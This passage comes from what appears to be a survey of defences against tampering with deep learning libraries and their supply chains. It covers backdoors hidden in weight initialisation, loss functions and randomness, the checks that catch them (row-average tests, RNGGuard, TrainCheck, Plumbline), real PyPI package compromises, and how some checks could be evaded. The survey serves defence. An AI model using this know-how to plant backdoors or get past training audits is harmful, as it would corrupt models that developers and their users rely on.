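Users can also test a new model themselves. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents 18 quick checks that need only a model and one batch of data. One check warns if every input gets the same output, which would expose a network whose hidden units are all off. Another compares the untrained network's loss with the logarithm of the number of classes, but it would miss the attack. If the last layer's offsets start at zero, a clothing classifier whose hidden units are all off gives all ten classes equal scores, so its loss is exactly log 10, the value the check expects.

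Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool, and the tool's checks caught 78% of the bugs. But only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 real silent training errors from another collection, were of a kind that such a tool could detect. The planted bugs were probably closer to what the checks look for. An attacker who had read the list of checks could avoid them all.

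### What accidental bugs suggest

Accidental bugs that silently change training are common and offer a rough comparison with tampering. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Junjie Chen and co-authors (2023) of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks. In 24.3% of cases, the program gave wrong results without crashing.

The best-documented case is BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. The optimiser came from DeepSpeed, a library for training across many GPUs, and was supposed to clip gradients, meaning shrink any that were too large. For layers that every GPU held in full, it clipped gradients only on the first GPU, so copies of the same layer received different updates and slowly drifted apart.

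The loss looked normal throughout. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that the developers took ten days to notice, and only because they were investigating a different error. Otherwise, the damage would have appeared when they merged the copies into one file. In a small reproduction, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

Another bug affected the helper processes that load training data. If they all start from the same seed, they make the same random choices and deliver identical data, so the model sees less variety than its developer intended. Nothing crashes, and the model still learns. Jiang and colleagues took their example from a Stack Overflow question about the problem.

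Gwardys found a third bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular package timm. The check replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second and compares the outputs for the remaining images, which should stay the same. In GCViT they changed, so one person's picture could affect the prediction for another's. The batch attacks by Küchler and colleagues break the same separation between inputs in a batch, but the check would find one of those attacks only if the test images happened to contain the trigger.

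Even visible symptoms can go unnoticed for days. Jiang and colleagues recount that during the training of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, the loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) still describes the usual monitoring of training runs as coarse, noisy and only periodic.

These cases make it plausible that tampering could go unnoticed for days or longer in a run that experts are watching. A backdoor should be harder to notice than any of these bugs, since it causes no misbehavior until an input contains the trigger. Tampering could be easier to recognize for someone reading the code, though, because an accidental bug looks like ordinary code, while a function that sorts random weights by sign has no innocent explanation. The known cases are also a biased sample because they include only bugs that people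 eventually found.

A victim who noticed poor results might still blame something other than tampering. Of 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues collected, 32% came from the users' own code, another 32% from the framework, and the rest from mathematical operations, hardware, compilers and other causes. On one company's platform, engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure serious enough to escalate.

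### Whether people would recognise it

Grosse and colleagues tested whether a victim of their attack would get useful advice. In late 2019 and early 2020, they collected questions about failing neural networks from Stack Overflow and a related site, and read the replies. Among 115 questions about networks that performed badly, the most common suggestions were about bugs in the program (32.2% of questions), the data (31.3%) and the choice of model (30.4%).

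Only four questions, or 3.5%, had a reply that might have exposed the attack. Three described networks that learned nothing or whose loss had gone badly wrong, which the attack is designed to avoid. The reply to the fourth recommended checking the gradients on a small batch. That check compares the library's gradients with a numerical estimate, and the attacked network would pass because its gradients are correct for its bad weights. To detect the attack, the user would have to notice how many of the gradients were zero.

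The percentages may understate what victims could learn. One of the useful replies advised looking for layers whose outputs are all zero or all nonzero. Other users gave it a score of 167, while the other useful replies had scores of 0 or 1. An experienced engineer may well know this advice. The study also measured what people recommended rather than what victims would do, and it predates AI assistants that can inspect a network themselves.

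Other studies asked people to read the code of a backdoored model. Langford and colleagues report a 37% detection rate, based on 11 people at one university, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students. Childress and colleagues call them "professional reviewers", which overstates their experience. The participants knew that some models contained backdoors and had two minutes to examine each one. They identified the backdoor in 11 of the 30 cases where there was one, and flagged something harmless in 10 of the 25 clean models.

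Participants found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2 four times out of five, but the one in GoogLeNet only once in eight. A third backdoor used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an ordinary x. The code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters, but only one of six participants found the backdoor.

Briglia and colleagues had 14 participants compare clean and backdoored versions of each of two models. Before anyone mentioned backdoors, participants preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 comparisons, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. After a warning, only one participant found a backdoor, and only in one of the models.

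Both studies are small and used backdoors that the researchers wrote to be hard to find. Two minutes is far less than a careful reviewer would spend on a change to PyTorch. But a real reviewer usually has no warning and sees thousands of harmless changes for every malicious one. The studies are good evidence that a quick reading is unreliable, but only weak evidence about how often a determined audit would fail.

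AI reviewers could read every change without getting tired. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored models to two chatbots. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found none of the backdoors. Google's Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it also often flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer.

Those systems are long obsolete. Plumbline, Amazon's system for validating language model training, is a better indication of what current agents can do. A coding agent plans and runs the checks, a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. In September and October 2026, this process found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. Because the problems were accidental and fixed numerical rules decided whether a check had failed, Plumbline is only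 indirect evidence that an AI reviewer would recognise deliberately hidden code. Current models would still very likely do much better than Bard did.

### Finding rearranged weights with an average

A very simple test exposes the attack on initial weights. Take the first table of the clothing classifier, which has 512 rows of n = 784 weights. For each row i, compute the average weight and divide it by its expected variation:

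zᵢ = √n · (average of row i) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the weights. In an honest table, the weights in a row are independent and have mean 0, so zᵢ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The most extreme of 512 such values is usually a little over 3.

In the upper rows, where the attack puts the negative weights, normally distributed weights average −0.80σ, which gives

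zᵢ ≈ −0.80 × √784 ≈ −22

The lower rows have values near +22. With PyTorch's default uniform distribution, the values are about ±24. An alarm set at 5 would almost never go off for an untampered table.

The second table needs the same test on its columns, because the attack sorts it by column and the row averages look normal. In the networks that Grosse and colleagues attacked, each column of the second table had 49 weights, so the test gives values of about ±5.6. For convolutional layers, the equivalent test averages the weights of each filter and of each input channel.

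The weaker versions of the attack don't escape detection. The shift attack moves rows without changing their averages. When the soft knockout attack treats a fifth of the weights as small, the formula of Grosse and colleagues gives those rows an average of −1.40σ, so their zᵢ is about −39, even further from zero than before.

An attacker who knows about the test could try to balance the positive and negative weights in each row. Clothing pictures are usually bright in the middle and black at the edges, so negative weights for the middle pixels and positive weights for the edges could switch a unit off while keeping the row's average near zero. But this attacker would need to know roughly what the data look like, whereas the original attack works on almost any task. Another test could look for these weight patterns.

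The test takes a fraction of a second. The main obstacle is thinking to run it, because the usual summaries of a weight table look normal. Where the test runs also matters, because a malicious package in the same program can overwrite the testing function, as Gao and colleagues showed.

### Checking random numbers as the program runs

RNGGuard, the defence that Prabhu and colleagues built, monitors PyTorch's basic random functions and has two modes. Its static mode uses an earlier analysis of the library's source code to find every function that uses random numbers. When the program runs, this mode replaces unsafe calls, for instance by supplying a generator seeded from the operating system. The dynamic mode also takes samples of 100 numbers and tests whether they fit the expected distribution.

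The tests slow training down. One epoch of training a small image network took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. With differential privacy, an epoch normally took 55 seconds, and full testing raised that to 571. Prabhu and colleagues reduced the 571 seconds to 108 by letting training continue during the tests and testing only every tenth sequence of numbers.

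They tried RNGGuard on a tampered version of Kaiming initialisation that returned uniformly distributed weights instead of normal ones. RNGGuard detected the change in both modes. In static mode, it noticed that the function called the wrong random function, and in dynamic mode the weights failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap D between the observed and expected cumulative distributions:

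D = max over x of |F₁₀₀(x) − F(x)|

F₁₀₀(x) is the share of the 100 numbers that are at most x, and F(x) is the expected share. RNGGuard warns when the p-value is below 0.01, which for 100 numbers means a gap of about 0.16 between the two shares. A uniform distribution with the same mean and variance as the normal one differs from it by at most 0.06, so a single test would usually miss it. The tampered weights probably had a different range as well. The threshold also produces a false warning in about 1% of tests on untampered numbers, so a user would have to check how often warnings occur.

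Prabhu and colleagues did not try rearranged weights, and RNGGuard would probably miss them. The malicious function would call the correct random function, whose output would pass the tests, and then sort the weights. Testing 100 neighbouring weights in the finished table would reveal the attack, because nearly all of them would have the same sign.

Other tools can also miss bad randomness. DeltaSiege, which looks for violations of differential privacy, reported about as many violations in Opacus with a secure generator as with an insecure one. It tests the distribution of the noise and can't detect whether an outsider could predict the noise.

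### Rules that training should follow

Jiang and colleagues designed TrainCheck to notice errors that do not show in the loss. It records how correctly working example programs run and infers rules from them, called training invariants. One rule might be that the optimiser's step must change the weights, and another that copies of a layer on different GPUs must stay identical. TrainCheck then checks these rules while another model trains.

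TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one training step of the fault first occurring. When the BLOOM bug was reproduced, TrainCheck caught it in the third step. Monitors that watched the loss, accuracy and similar measures caught only two errors, both in models that had stopped learning completely. On programs without known bugs, fewer than 2% of TrainCheck's rules raised false alarms when it learned from five or six examples. It usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy program took 1.6 times as long.

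Deliberate tampering is harder for TrainCheck, for several reasons:

- It records a hash of each tensor and not its values. This is enough to notice that two copies differ, but not that a gradient contains extra noise.
- It can't see inside compiled code. It works only on Python and interferes with `torch.compile`, so a changed kernel is out of its reach.
- From about 3,000 possible rules, Jiang and colleagues kept 100, leaving out well-tested functions such as ReLU that rarely change. An attacker could choose one of those.
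- If the example programs run on the tampered library, TrainCheck may learn the tampering as normal behaviour.

The blind backdoor might still break one of its rules, because the altered loss function runs the model an extra time. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest looking for that extra run by comparing the computation with a trusted computational graph. Before training, someone records the graph of operations from a trusted version of the code and signs it, so that later changes to the record are detectable. During training, the program's actual graph must match the record. The two-layer clothing classifier has two matrix multiplications in its forward pass. The blind attack would increase this to four, because the doctored batch also has to pass through the network.

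A matching graph shows that the program performed the expected operations, but not that it used the right numbers. Rearranged weights, a harmful batch order and a rigged choice of dropout units all leave the graph unchanged. So do the simplest augmentation backdoors, which relabel pictures before they reach the model. A tampered kernel can keep the original operation's name. The graph also has to come from code the attacker doesn't control, and someone must approve a new one after every legitimate change to the model or its loss.

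Inspecting a graph without a trusted copy is harder. Langford and colleagues recommend examining the compiled graph, where a hidden detector may appear as a separate path from the input to the output. Their detectors have to read something whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw picture or the final scores, so a reviewer can focus on those parts. They also suggest banning long chains of operations that have no weights, with exceptions for legitimate ones. Some ordinary models, including the object detector YOLOv5, look just as suspicious. One common tool for drawing models shows only components with weights, so it leaves out most of these backdoors.

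### Comparing with another implementation

If two libraries perform the same calculation and give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Tools such as CRADLE, Audee and NNSmith use this principle to find bugs in deep learning libraries and compilers. The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. It will miss a backdoor if the test inputs don't include its trigger, and it will miss an error in a component that both libraries share.

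Plumbline applies the principle to a single training step. It runs the step in the training framework and again in a separate implementation, usually Hugging Face's code for the model, on an ordinary processor with higher numerical precision. For each group of layers, it computes the relative difference between the two gradients:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The check fails if s is more than four times the normal noise. Wen and colleagues measure this noise by repeating the same run and by comparing low-precision with high-precision results from the reference code.

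A blind backdoor that is active during the test could easily exceed this limit. In the earlier example, the backdoor's gradient g₂ was at right angles to the honest gradient g₁ and three times as long, and the attack combined them as 0.9g₁ + 0.1g₂. The difference from g₁ is then

s = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32

The tampering would pass the gradient check only if the normal noise were about 8% or more. Plumbline also recomputes the loss from the model's outputs, which would expose the extra term even if the gradients were similar.

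However, testing one step would probably miss an attack that started late in training, as the ImageNet attack did, or that affected only one batch in ten. Plumbline also runs the full model for 100 steps, but it checks only whether that run follows its recipe and stays stable. Comparing every step would mean repeating the whole training run.

The reference code must also be independent of the code being checked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that if the framework runs the same Hugging Face code as the reference, this check can't detect a bug in that code. An attacker who tampered with it would therefore corrupt both sides of the comparison.

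TrainVerify, a system by Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), uses formal proof rather than testing to check that a plan for splitting a model's training across many devices is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification. The proof holds for all inputs, including unknown triggers. But it covers only the plan, so a tampered kernel could still carry out a correct plan incorrectly.

### What the undetectability proof leaves open

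Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if their cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test of the cosine network's weights, including row averages, can find the backdoor. Childress and colleagues summarise the result as though it covered altered weights in general, but it doesn't show that the rearranged weights of Grosse and colleagues would be hard to detect.

The proof also implies that collecting more numbers from the tampered random number function and running statistical tests on them would not help, because they are the same numbers that end up in the model. If the program's seed is known, an exact comparison with an unmodified generator would help. Both should produce the same numbers from that seed, so a single mismatch beyond rounding shows that something is wrong.

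The proof also doesn't rule out detecting tampering by inspecting the library's code. A reviewer only needs to notice that a function meant to draw normal random numbers also does something else, and doesn't have to find the secret key. This is much easier to notice in Python source than in a compiled kernel.

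## Securing how library code is written, built and delivered

Reading PyTorch's source code protects a user only if the wheel they install was built from that source. Projects and their users have several controls to ensure this, each of which removes some of an attacker's access but not all of it.

### From a proposed change to a published file

In code review, someone other than the author approves a change. A protected branch makes this approval mandatory, because GitHub blocks changes from being merged into the main code until the required people have approved them. This prevents outsiders from changing the source directly, but maintainers can still approve bad code, by mistake or on purpose, and an administrator can switch the protection off.

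In the October attack on LiteLLM, the approval rules worked until the attacker used the owner's token to disable them. GitHub normally requires users to repeat two-factor authentication before such a sensitive step, but Wang explains that the stolen token was exempt because it came from GitHub's command-line tool. The attacker had already collected other credentials by adding commits to branches of internal repositories, where automated jobs ran the new code with access to secrets. Rules about merging don't prevent this, because the jobs can run before a merge.

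An isolated build machine starts clean, builds one release and is then deleted. An intruder from an earlier job therefore cannot remain on it until the release is built, as was possible on the PyTorch machines that Stawinski and Khan reached. The source code and any tools that the build downloads can still be malicious. LiteLLM listed a shared build environment as one of three factors behind its March incident, in which a compromised security scanner exposed the publishing token. The scanner only needed to read code, so it did not need access to that token. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project had moved to a new system with isolated environments by 30 March.

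The publishing token itself is another weak point. PyPI's replacement for it, Trusted Publishing, works as follows:

1. The project tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish its package.
2. When that workflow runs, the build platform gives it a signed identity token naming the repository and workflow.
3. PyPI compares the identity token with the project's registration and returns an upload token that soon expires.

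PyPI points out that a thief can use an ordinary token months after stealing it, even if the project never noticed the theft. Trusted Publishing removes that kind of access, but not the access of someone who controls the workflow or runs code inside it. Projects also have to revoke their old tokens. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, but the attacker used a token that still worked. PyPI later opened an issue about detecting tokens that go unused while a project publishes through Trusted Publishing.

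Attackers have already adapted to short-lived credentials. The second malicious version of agent-framework looked for GitHub jobs with permission to request identity tokens, and requested some. According to Read, if a company's Azure account trusts such a job, these tokens give access to the account without a stored password.

### What an attestation proves

A package attestation is a signed statement tying a published package to the repository and workflow that built it. PyPI has supported attestations since November 2024, under the Python standard PEP 740. They replaced PGP signatures, which PyPI had already disabled. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, which helped build the feature, lists easier key handling and a verifiable link to the source among the improvements.

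The signing relies on Sigstore, a free public signing service:

1. The build job generates a new pair of keys and shows Sigstore its identity token.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
3. The job computes the package's hash h and signs a statement containing h and the file's name.
4. A public log records the signature, and the job discards the private key.
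5. PyPI verifies the attestation and publishes it next to the package.

Someone who downloads a file F can then check that

SHA-256(F) = h

and that the certificate names the repository and workflow they expected. Changing a single byte of F changes its hash completely. If users make these checks, an attacker can no longer alter a finished file or upload one with a stolen PyPI token. The attacker can still tamper with anything that happens before the signature, including the source, the build's dependencies and the build job itself.

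### Malicious releases with valid attestations

At least two malicious versions of a deep learning library have carried valid attestations. They were the first two of the four malicious ultralytics releases in December 2024. Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to the security company Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disagreed and pointed to the valid attestations on those packages. PyPI's own analysis supports Woodruff. The signing process worked correctly on packages that contained malware.

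The attestations did help the investigators by showing that the first two versions had come through the project's own workflow. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or enter during the build. The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. A user who checked only for a valid attestation would have rejected the last two versions but installed the first two.

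A larger case followed on 11 May 2026 on npm, the JavaScript package registry. According to SLSA (2026), attackers compromised 84 files belonging to 42 packages from the TanStack project, and their worm spread to more than 170 packages. LiteLLM reports that the campaign also reached two packages on PyPI, including the one programs use to call Mistral's models. The attackers extracted an identity token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore, so nobody could tell the resulting attestations from genuine ones.

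SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is also the name of the framework that this organisation maintains for grading builds. Its build levels can be put roughly like this:

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The build produces a record of how it made the package | Forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform produces and signs the record | Attack the platform from inside a build |
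| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from the project's own build steps | Change the source or the build instructions |

Several reports described the TanStack packages as having valid Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project objects that the build platform did not meet the isolation requirements for that level. This seems a fair defence of the standard, but it does little to help users, who can't tell from a valid signature how well the platform isolates its builds and have to find out some other way.

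Even perfect isolation would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker changed the build's instructions. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, reports that LiteLLM had introduced a separate release repository, Trusted Publishing and signed Docker images after the March attack. It had also announced plans for SLSA build records. An attestation for the malicious package would have named the genuine release repository, because the workflow ran there, even though the source came from elsewhere.

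Wang does not say whether the Python package had such an attestation. In November, LiteLLM began signing its images with short-lived keys instead of a stored one. This protects against theft of the signing key, but the October attacker did not need to steal one.

A missing attestation can also be a warning if earlier releases had them. *pylock.toml*, a standard format for lock files, can store attestation data for this reason. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users of such a file would have noticed something odd when an attacker uploaded releases directly to PyPI. That would not have helped users of agent-framework, which had no attestations, but there were other clues. Read found no tag for the malicious version in Microsoft's repository, and that version was published only as a wheel, whereas the project's real releases also include a source archive and a matching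 core package.

### What users can control

A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program needs. If it also contains the packages' hashes, the installer rejects any file that differs from the one the user chose. This stops an attacker from substituting a new version, or a package with the same name from another index, as in the torchtriton attack. It does not protect against malware that was already in the package when the user made the lock file. PyPI warns that a common command, `pip freeze`, records only names and versions, so its output is not a secure lock file.

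The two attacks on LiteLLM show that a user's protection depends heavily on what they pin. In March, the official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to fixed versions, according to a notice relayed in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. In October, the image itself contained the attacker's version. Park lists the affected labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", which a project moves to a new image at each release. Anyone who had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have kept the clean one.

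A waiting period, or cooldown, tells the installer to ignore releases newer than, say, three days. PyPI recommends this setting for pip and for uv, another popular installer. It would have been very effective against recent thefts:

| Malicious release | Time available on PyPI |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (a communications package), March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
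| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1, November 2026 | About 55 minutes |

Malicious releases can reach many machines even when they are available only briefly. Park cites a count of about 49,000 downloads for the October version of LiteLLM, although this includes downloads by mirrors and build systems. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI's staff and volunteers handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within a day. That excludes the time before a package is reported, however. The torchtriton package went unnoticed for about five days, so a three-day wait would have ended before anyone raised the alarm.

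Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. A small change to a gradient could easily stay hidden for months, in which case a three-day delay would not help. Waiting also delays urgent repairs. LiteLLM was due to disclose an unrelated vulnerability six days after the October attack, and its users needed the fix. To avoid such delays, two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default.

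A private mirror is a company's own registry of approved packages. Machines that install only from the mirror don't receive a new PyPI upload until someone copies it to the mirror, so an outsider can no longer reach them by registering a familiar name on PyPI. If the installer also checks PyPI, the weakness that the torchtriton attacker used returns. A mirror that copies new releases automatically will also copy malicious ones.

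### Building the same file twice

A reproducible build gives identical bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same source. Let B(s, e) be the file that results from source s with build tools e. If the published file is F, then independent builders can each check whether

SHA-256(B(s, e)) = SHA-256(F)

If the hashes match, the official build machine produced the same package as the independent builders. An attacker who controls only that machine can no longer change the package unnoticed. An attacker could still do so by controlling the source or a build tool that every builder uses, such as the compiler in Thompson's attack.

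Comparing a release's source files with the public repository can reveal signs of tampering. Singh describes how SafeDep did this for every file in the source archive of LiteLLM 1.107.0. The archive matched a later commit than the one tagged for the release, except for five edited files and a missing folder. Four of the edits also appear in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line telling the build tool to copy a folder named "cook", which held the malware, into the wheel. That folder was not in the attacker's source archive. A wheel rebuilt from LiteLLM's public code would have lacked the three malicious files.

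This is harder for a deep learning library with thousands of compiled kernels. Different compiler versions can produce different machine code from the same source. The earlier problem with PyTorch's AMD wheel shows that the build image can also affect the result unintentionally. An investigator who finds a difference must work out whether it is harmless.

### Training without secrets or an open network

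A company can also assume that a malicious package will get in and limit what it can do. If the training machine holds no passwords and cannot contact the internet, malware has little to steal and nowhere to send it. The malware can still read and change everything in the training run. It can also hide data in the finished model, as Song and colleagues showed, and isolation no longer contains that data once the model leaves the machine.

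Removing secrets means more than deleting password files. The agent-framework malware read the settings of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested tokens for 12 kinds of resource from Azure's internal identity service, and a cloud machine can often obtain such tokens without a password. Closing the network also means restricting DNS queries, which many firewalls allow and which the torchtriton malware used to send out files.

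### How the controls fared against real attacks

The table shows what the project could have done and which safeguards the attacker got past. In some cases the cause is uncertain, so the second column is a judgement.

| Attack | What the project could have done | What did not stop it | Valid attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Register the name on PyPI | Review of PyTorch's source | No, PyPI had none in 2022 |
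| ultralytics, first two versions | Build releases without a shared cache | Trusted Publishing, attestations | Yes |
| ultralytics, last two versions | Revoke the old token | Trusted Publishing | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Use Trusted Publishing and keep no tokens | Review of LiteLLM's source | No |
| PyTorch Lightning | Probably protect its publishing credentials better | Review of Lightning's source | Not reported |
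| TanStack, on npm | Use a build platform that meets Build L3 | Attestations | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Revoke the leaked key | Approval rules, Trusted Publishing, image signing | Not reported |
| agent-framework | Unclear, as the cause is unconfirmed | Review of Microsoft's source | No |

Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the malware in PyTorch Lightning could itself publish infected packages. A project can therefore be harmed by someone else's mistake.

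A lock file with hashes, made before the attack, would have protected users in every row. It is probably the best single precaution for someone who trains models, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the maintainers. But users eventually have to update it, and they need some reason to believe the new versions are clean.

These delivery controls don't stop someone from editing the installed library on a shared computer, which the anonymous posts accuse the ByteDance intern of doing. Installing the library where ordinary users cannot write to it would prevent that. Comparing the installed files with their published hashes could reveal such edits afterwards, unless the attacker changes functions only in memory.

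### How many projects use them

Trusted Publishing has spread quickly. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use it and that it accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded that year, though most uploads still used another method. Total monthly uploads also grew, from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025 (PyPI, 2025). More than 52% of PyPI's active users had a second login factor that resists phishing, such as a hardware key.

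When PyPI launched attestations, projects had already published more than 20,000 of them (PyPI, 2024), but only just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects took part, according to Sigstore. Projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool now produce attestations automatically. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks which of the 360 have an attestation for their latest release. These counts don't measure how many users check the attestations.

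PyTorch has handled some of these risks differently. In 2025, its security policy required every release build to run on a machine created for that build and forbade cached files. The first rule addresses the weakness that Stawinski and Khan demonstrated, and the second would have blocked an attack like the one on Ultralytics. The policy also kept the credentials for publishing to PyPI out of GitHub, so a person had to publish each release.

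An attacker who took over PyTorch's GitHub repository could therefore not have published a release as easily as LiteLLM's attacker did. Uploading manually may well be the safer choice for a project with PyTorch's resources, but it does not produce a PyPI attestation, because PyPI ties attestations to Trusted Publishing. Without an attestation, outsiders have to trust that the person uploaded what the build machine made.

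TensorFlow and JAX use Bazel, a build tool from Google. In 2025, their build files pinned the Python version and the hashes of the Python packages that a build needs. Pinning keeps a changed package out of the build and makes the build easier to repeat, although two builds may still produce different bytes.

The libraries' security advice to users mostly concerns untrusted models, not modified library code. The security policies of PyTorch and TensorFlow both warn that a model is effectively a program, and advise people to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. This is good advice for handling files from strangers, but it assumes that the library loading the file has not been tampered with.

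Surveys suggest that practitioners have given these attacks little attention. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews took place before all the incidents in the table, so fewer organisations may lack these tools now.

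A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers seldom have. This criticism applies less to library tampering, because a modified library can read the model's architecture and training data directly.

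### Law and official guidance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most direct legal duties. It applies to products with digital elements on the EU market, including software. A manufacturer that builds a product on PyTorch must take due care that the library doesn't compromise the product's security, even though the library is free. The manufacturer must also keep a list of the product's components, including at least the top-level ones. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

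The reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident counts as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product. A backdoor in a library's loss function should qualify if the manufacturer finds it.

The Act requires less of open-source developers. Volunteers who contribute code outside a commercial activity have no duties under it. An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use can count as a "steward". Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. The PyTorch Foundation appears to fit this description. A company that trains a model only for its own use places no product on the market, so the Act does not require it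 to check its libraries.

Guidance from national cyber agencies is broader but voluntary. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American agencies published with partners from other countries in 2023, recommends obtaining libraries from verified sources, monitoring suppliers' security and, for critical systems, having an alternative ready in case a supplier's security falls short. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by the US National Security Agency and its partners in 2024, recommends checking hashes and digital signatures and running models in isolated environments. Following either document would have helped against a substituted package, but not against the LiteLLM images of October, which were genuinely signed.

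### Where code comes from and what it computes

Provenance is a verifiable record of which source, build process and publisher a file came from. In its most complete form, it establishes that the file with hash h came from source s through workflow W. This doesn't imply that the code is free of tampering, which is defined by whether a function f′ gives the same results as the honest function f on every input.

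The controls on how a library is written, built and delivered can all work as intended and still let a backdoor through. Suppose a trusted PyTorch maintainer adds a blind backdoor to a loss function and a colleague approves it after a quick reading. An isolated machine builds the release, Sigstore signs it, and independent builders reproduce it byte for byte. Users wait three days before adding its hash to their lock files and copying it to their private mirrors. Every model they train with that loss function learns the backdoor.

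The controls still make this attack much harder. Without them, anyone who steals a token, registers a forgotten name or corrupts a build cache can change what users install. The controls force the attacker to put the change in the source, where other people can read it and the project's history keeps a copy under a contributor's name. That name may be false, or may belong to a patient attacker like the one behind xz-utils. AI agents with permission to approve changes would give attackers another way to get changes accepted. But the change would still be public, and someone could discover it for as long as people keep reading the code.

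## Checking the computation independently of the library

A backdoor that reaches users through official channels still has to change the result of some calculation. Users can look for that change by repeating the calculation with code the attacker hasn't modified.

### Repeating the run on other software

Tran and Dang (2026) checked a whole training run this way in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 168,574 medical questions, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a library they wrote from scratch in the programming language Zig.

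Both libraries gave a loss of 3.672389 for the untrained model. During training, the loss on unseen questions differed by 0.134% on average over 42 comparisons, and by 0.316% at most. The work also exposed 17 faults that testing a single implementation had missed. In the most harmful one, a program formatted the training text differently from the format the base model had learned, which raised the loss by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of the arithmetic faults.

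Tran and Dang used only one seed and didn't measure how much two PyTorch runs differ, so it isn't clear how good a match 0.134% is. A more serious problem for catching attackers is that two models with the same loss can behave differently on some inputs. The comparison should reveal sabotage that makes a model clearly worse, but it would probably miss the blind backdoor of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, which left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

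Plumbline compares the gradients of single training steps, which is more sensitive. The smallest change this can detect depends on how much two untampered calculations of the same gradient differ.

### Why honest runs differ

Because of rounding, the order of additions can change a total, and a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different GPU models have different numbers of processing units, so they divide the work differently and add the pieces in a different order. Some operations add each piece as soon as a thread finishes it, so even the same GPU can give two different totals. The library may also time several kernels and choose the fastest, and the fastest one can vary between runs.

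*DASH* (2026) reports that gradients differ by around 10⁻⁴ between repeated runs with ordinary kernels for attention, a central operation in language models. Low-precision numbers make the problem worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one.

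An attacker could exploit a checker's tolerance for small numerical differences. Chen and colleagues found that unmodified compilers shift a model's outputs by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², and they used such differences to build their backdoors. *OVIG* (2026) audits training by comparing gradients and sets its tolerance by experiment, so a harmful change within that tolerance could pass the audit.

Deterministic operators remove the need for a tolerance by making honest runs agree in every bit. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that PyTorch's setting for this adds 20–30% to training time. However, Srivastava and colleagues used such settings on three types of GPU and still got three different models.

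RepOps is a library of operators that give the same result on different GPUs. The company Gensyn built it for a system named Verde, which Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum:

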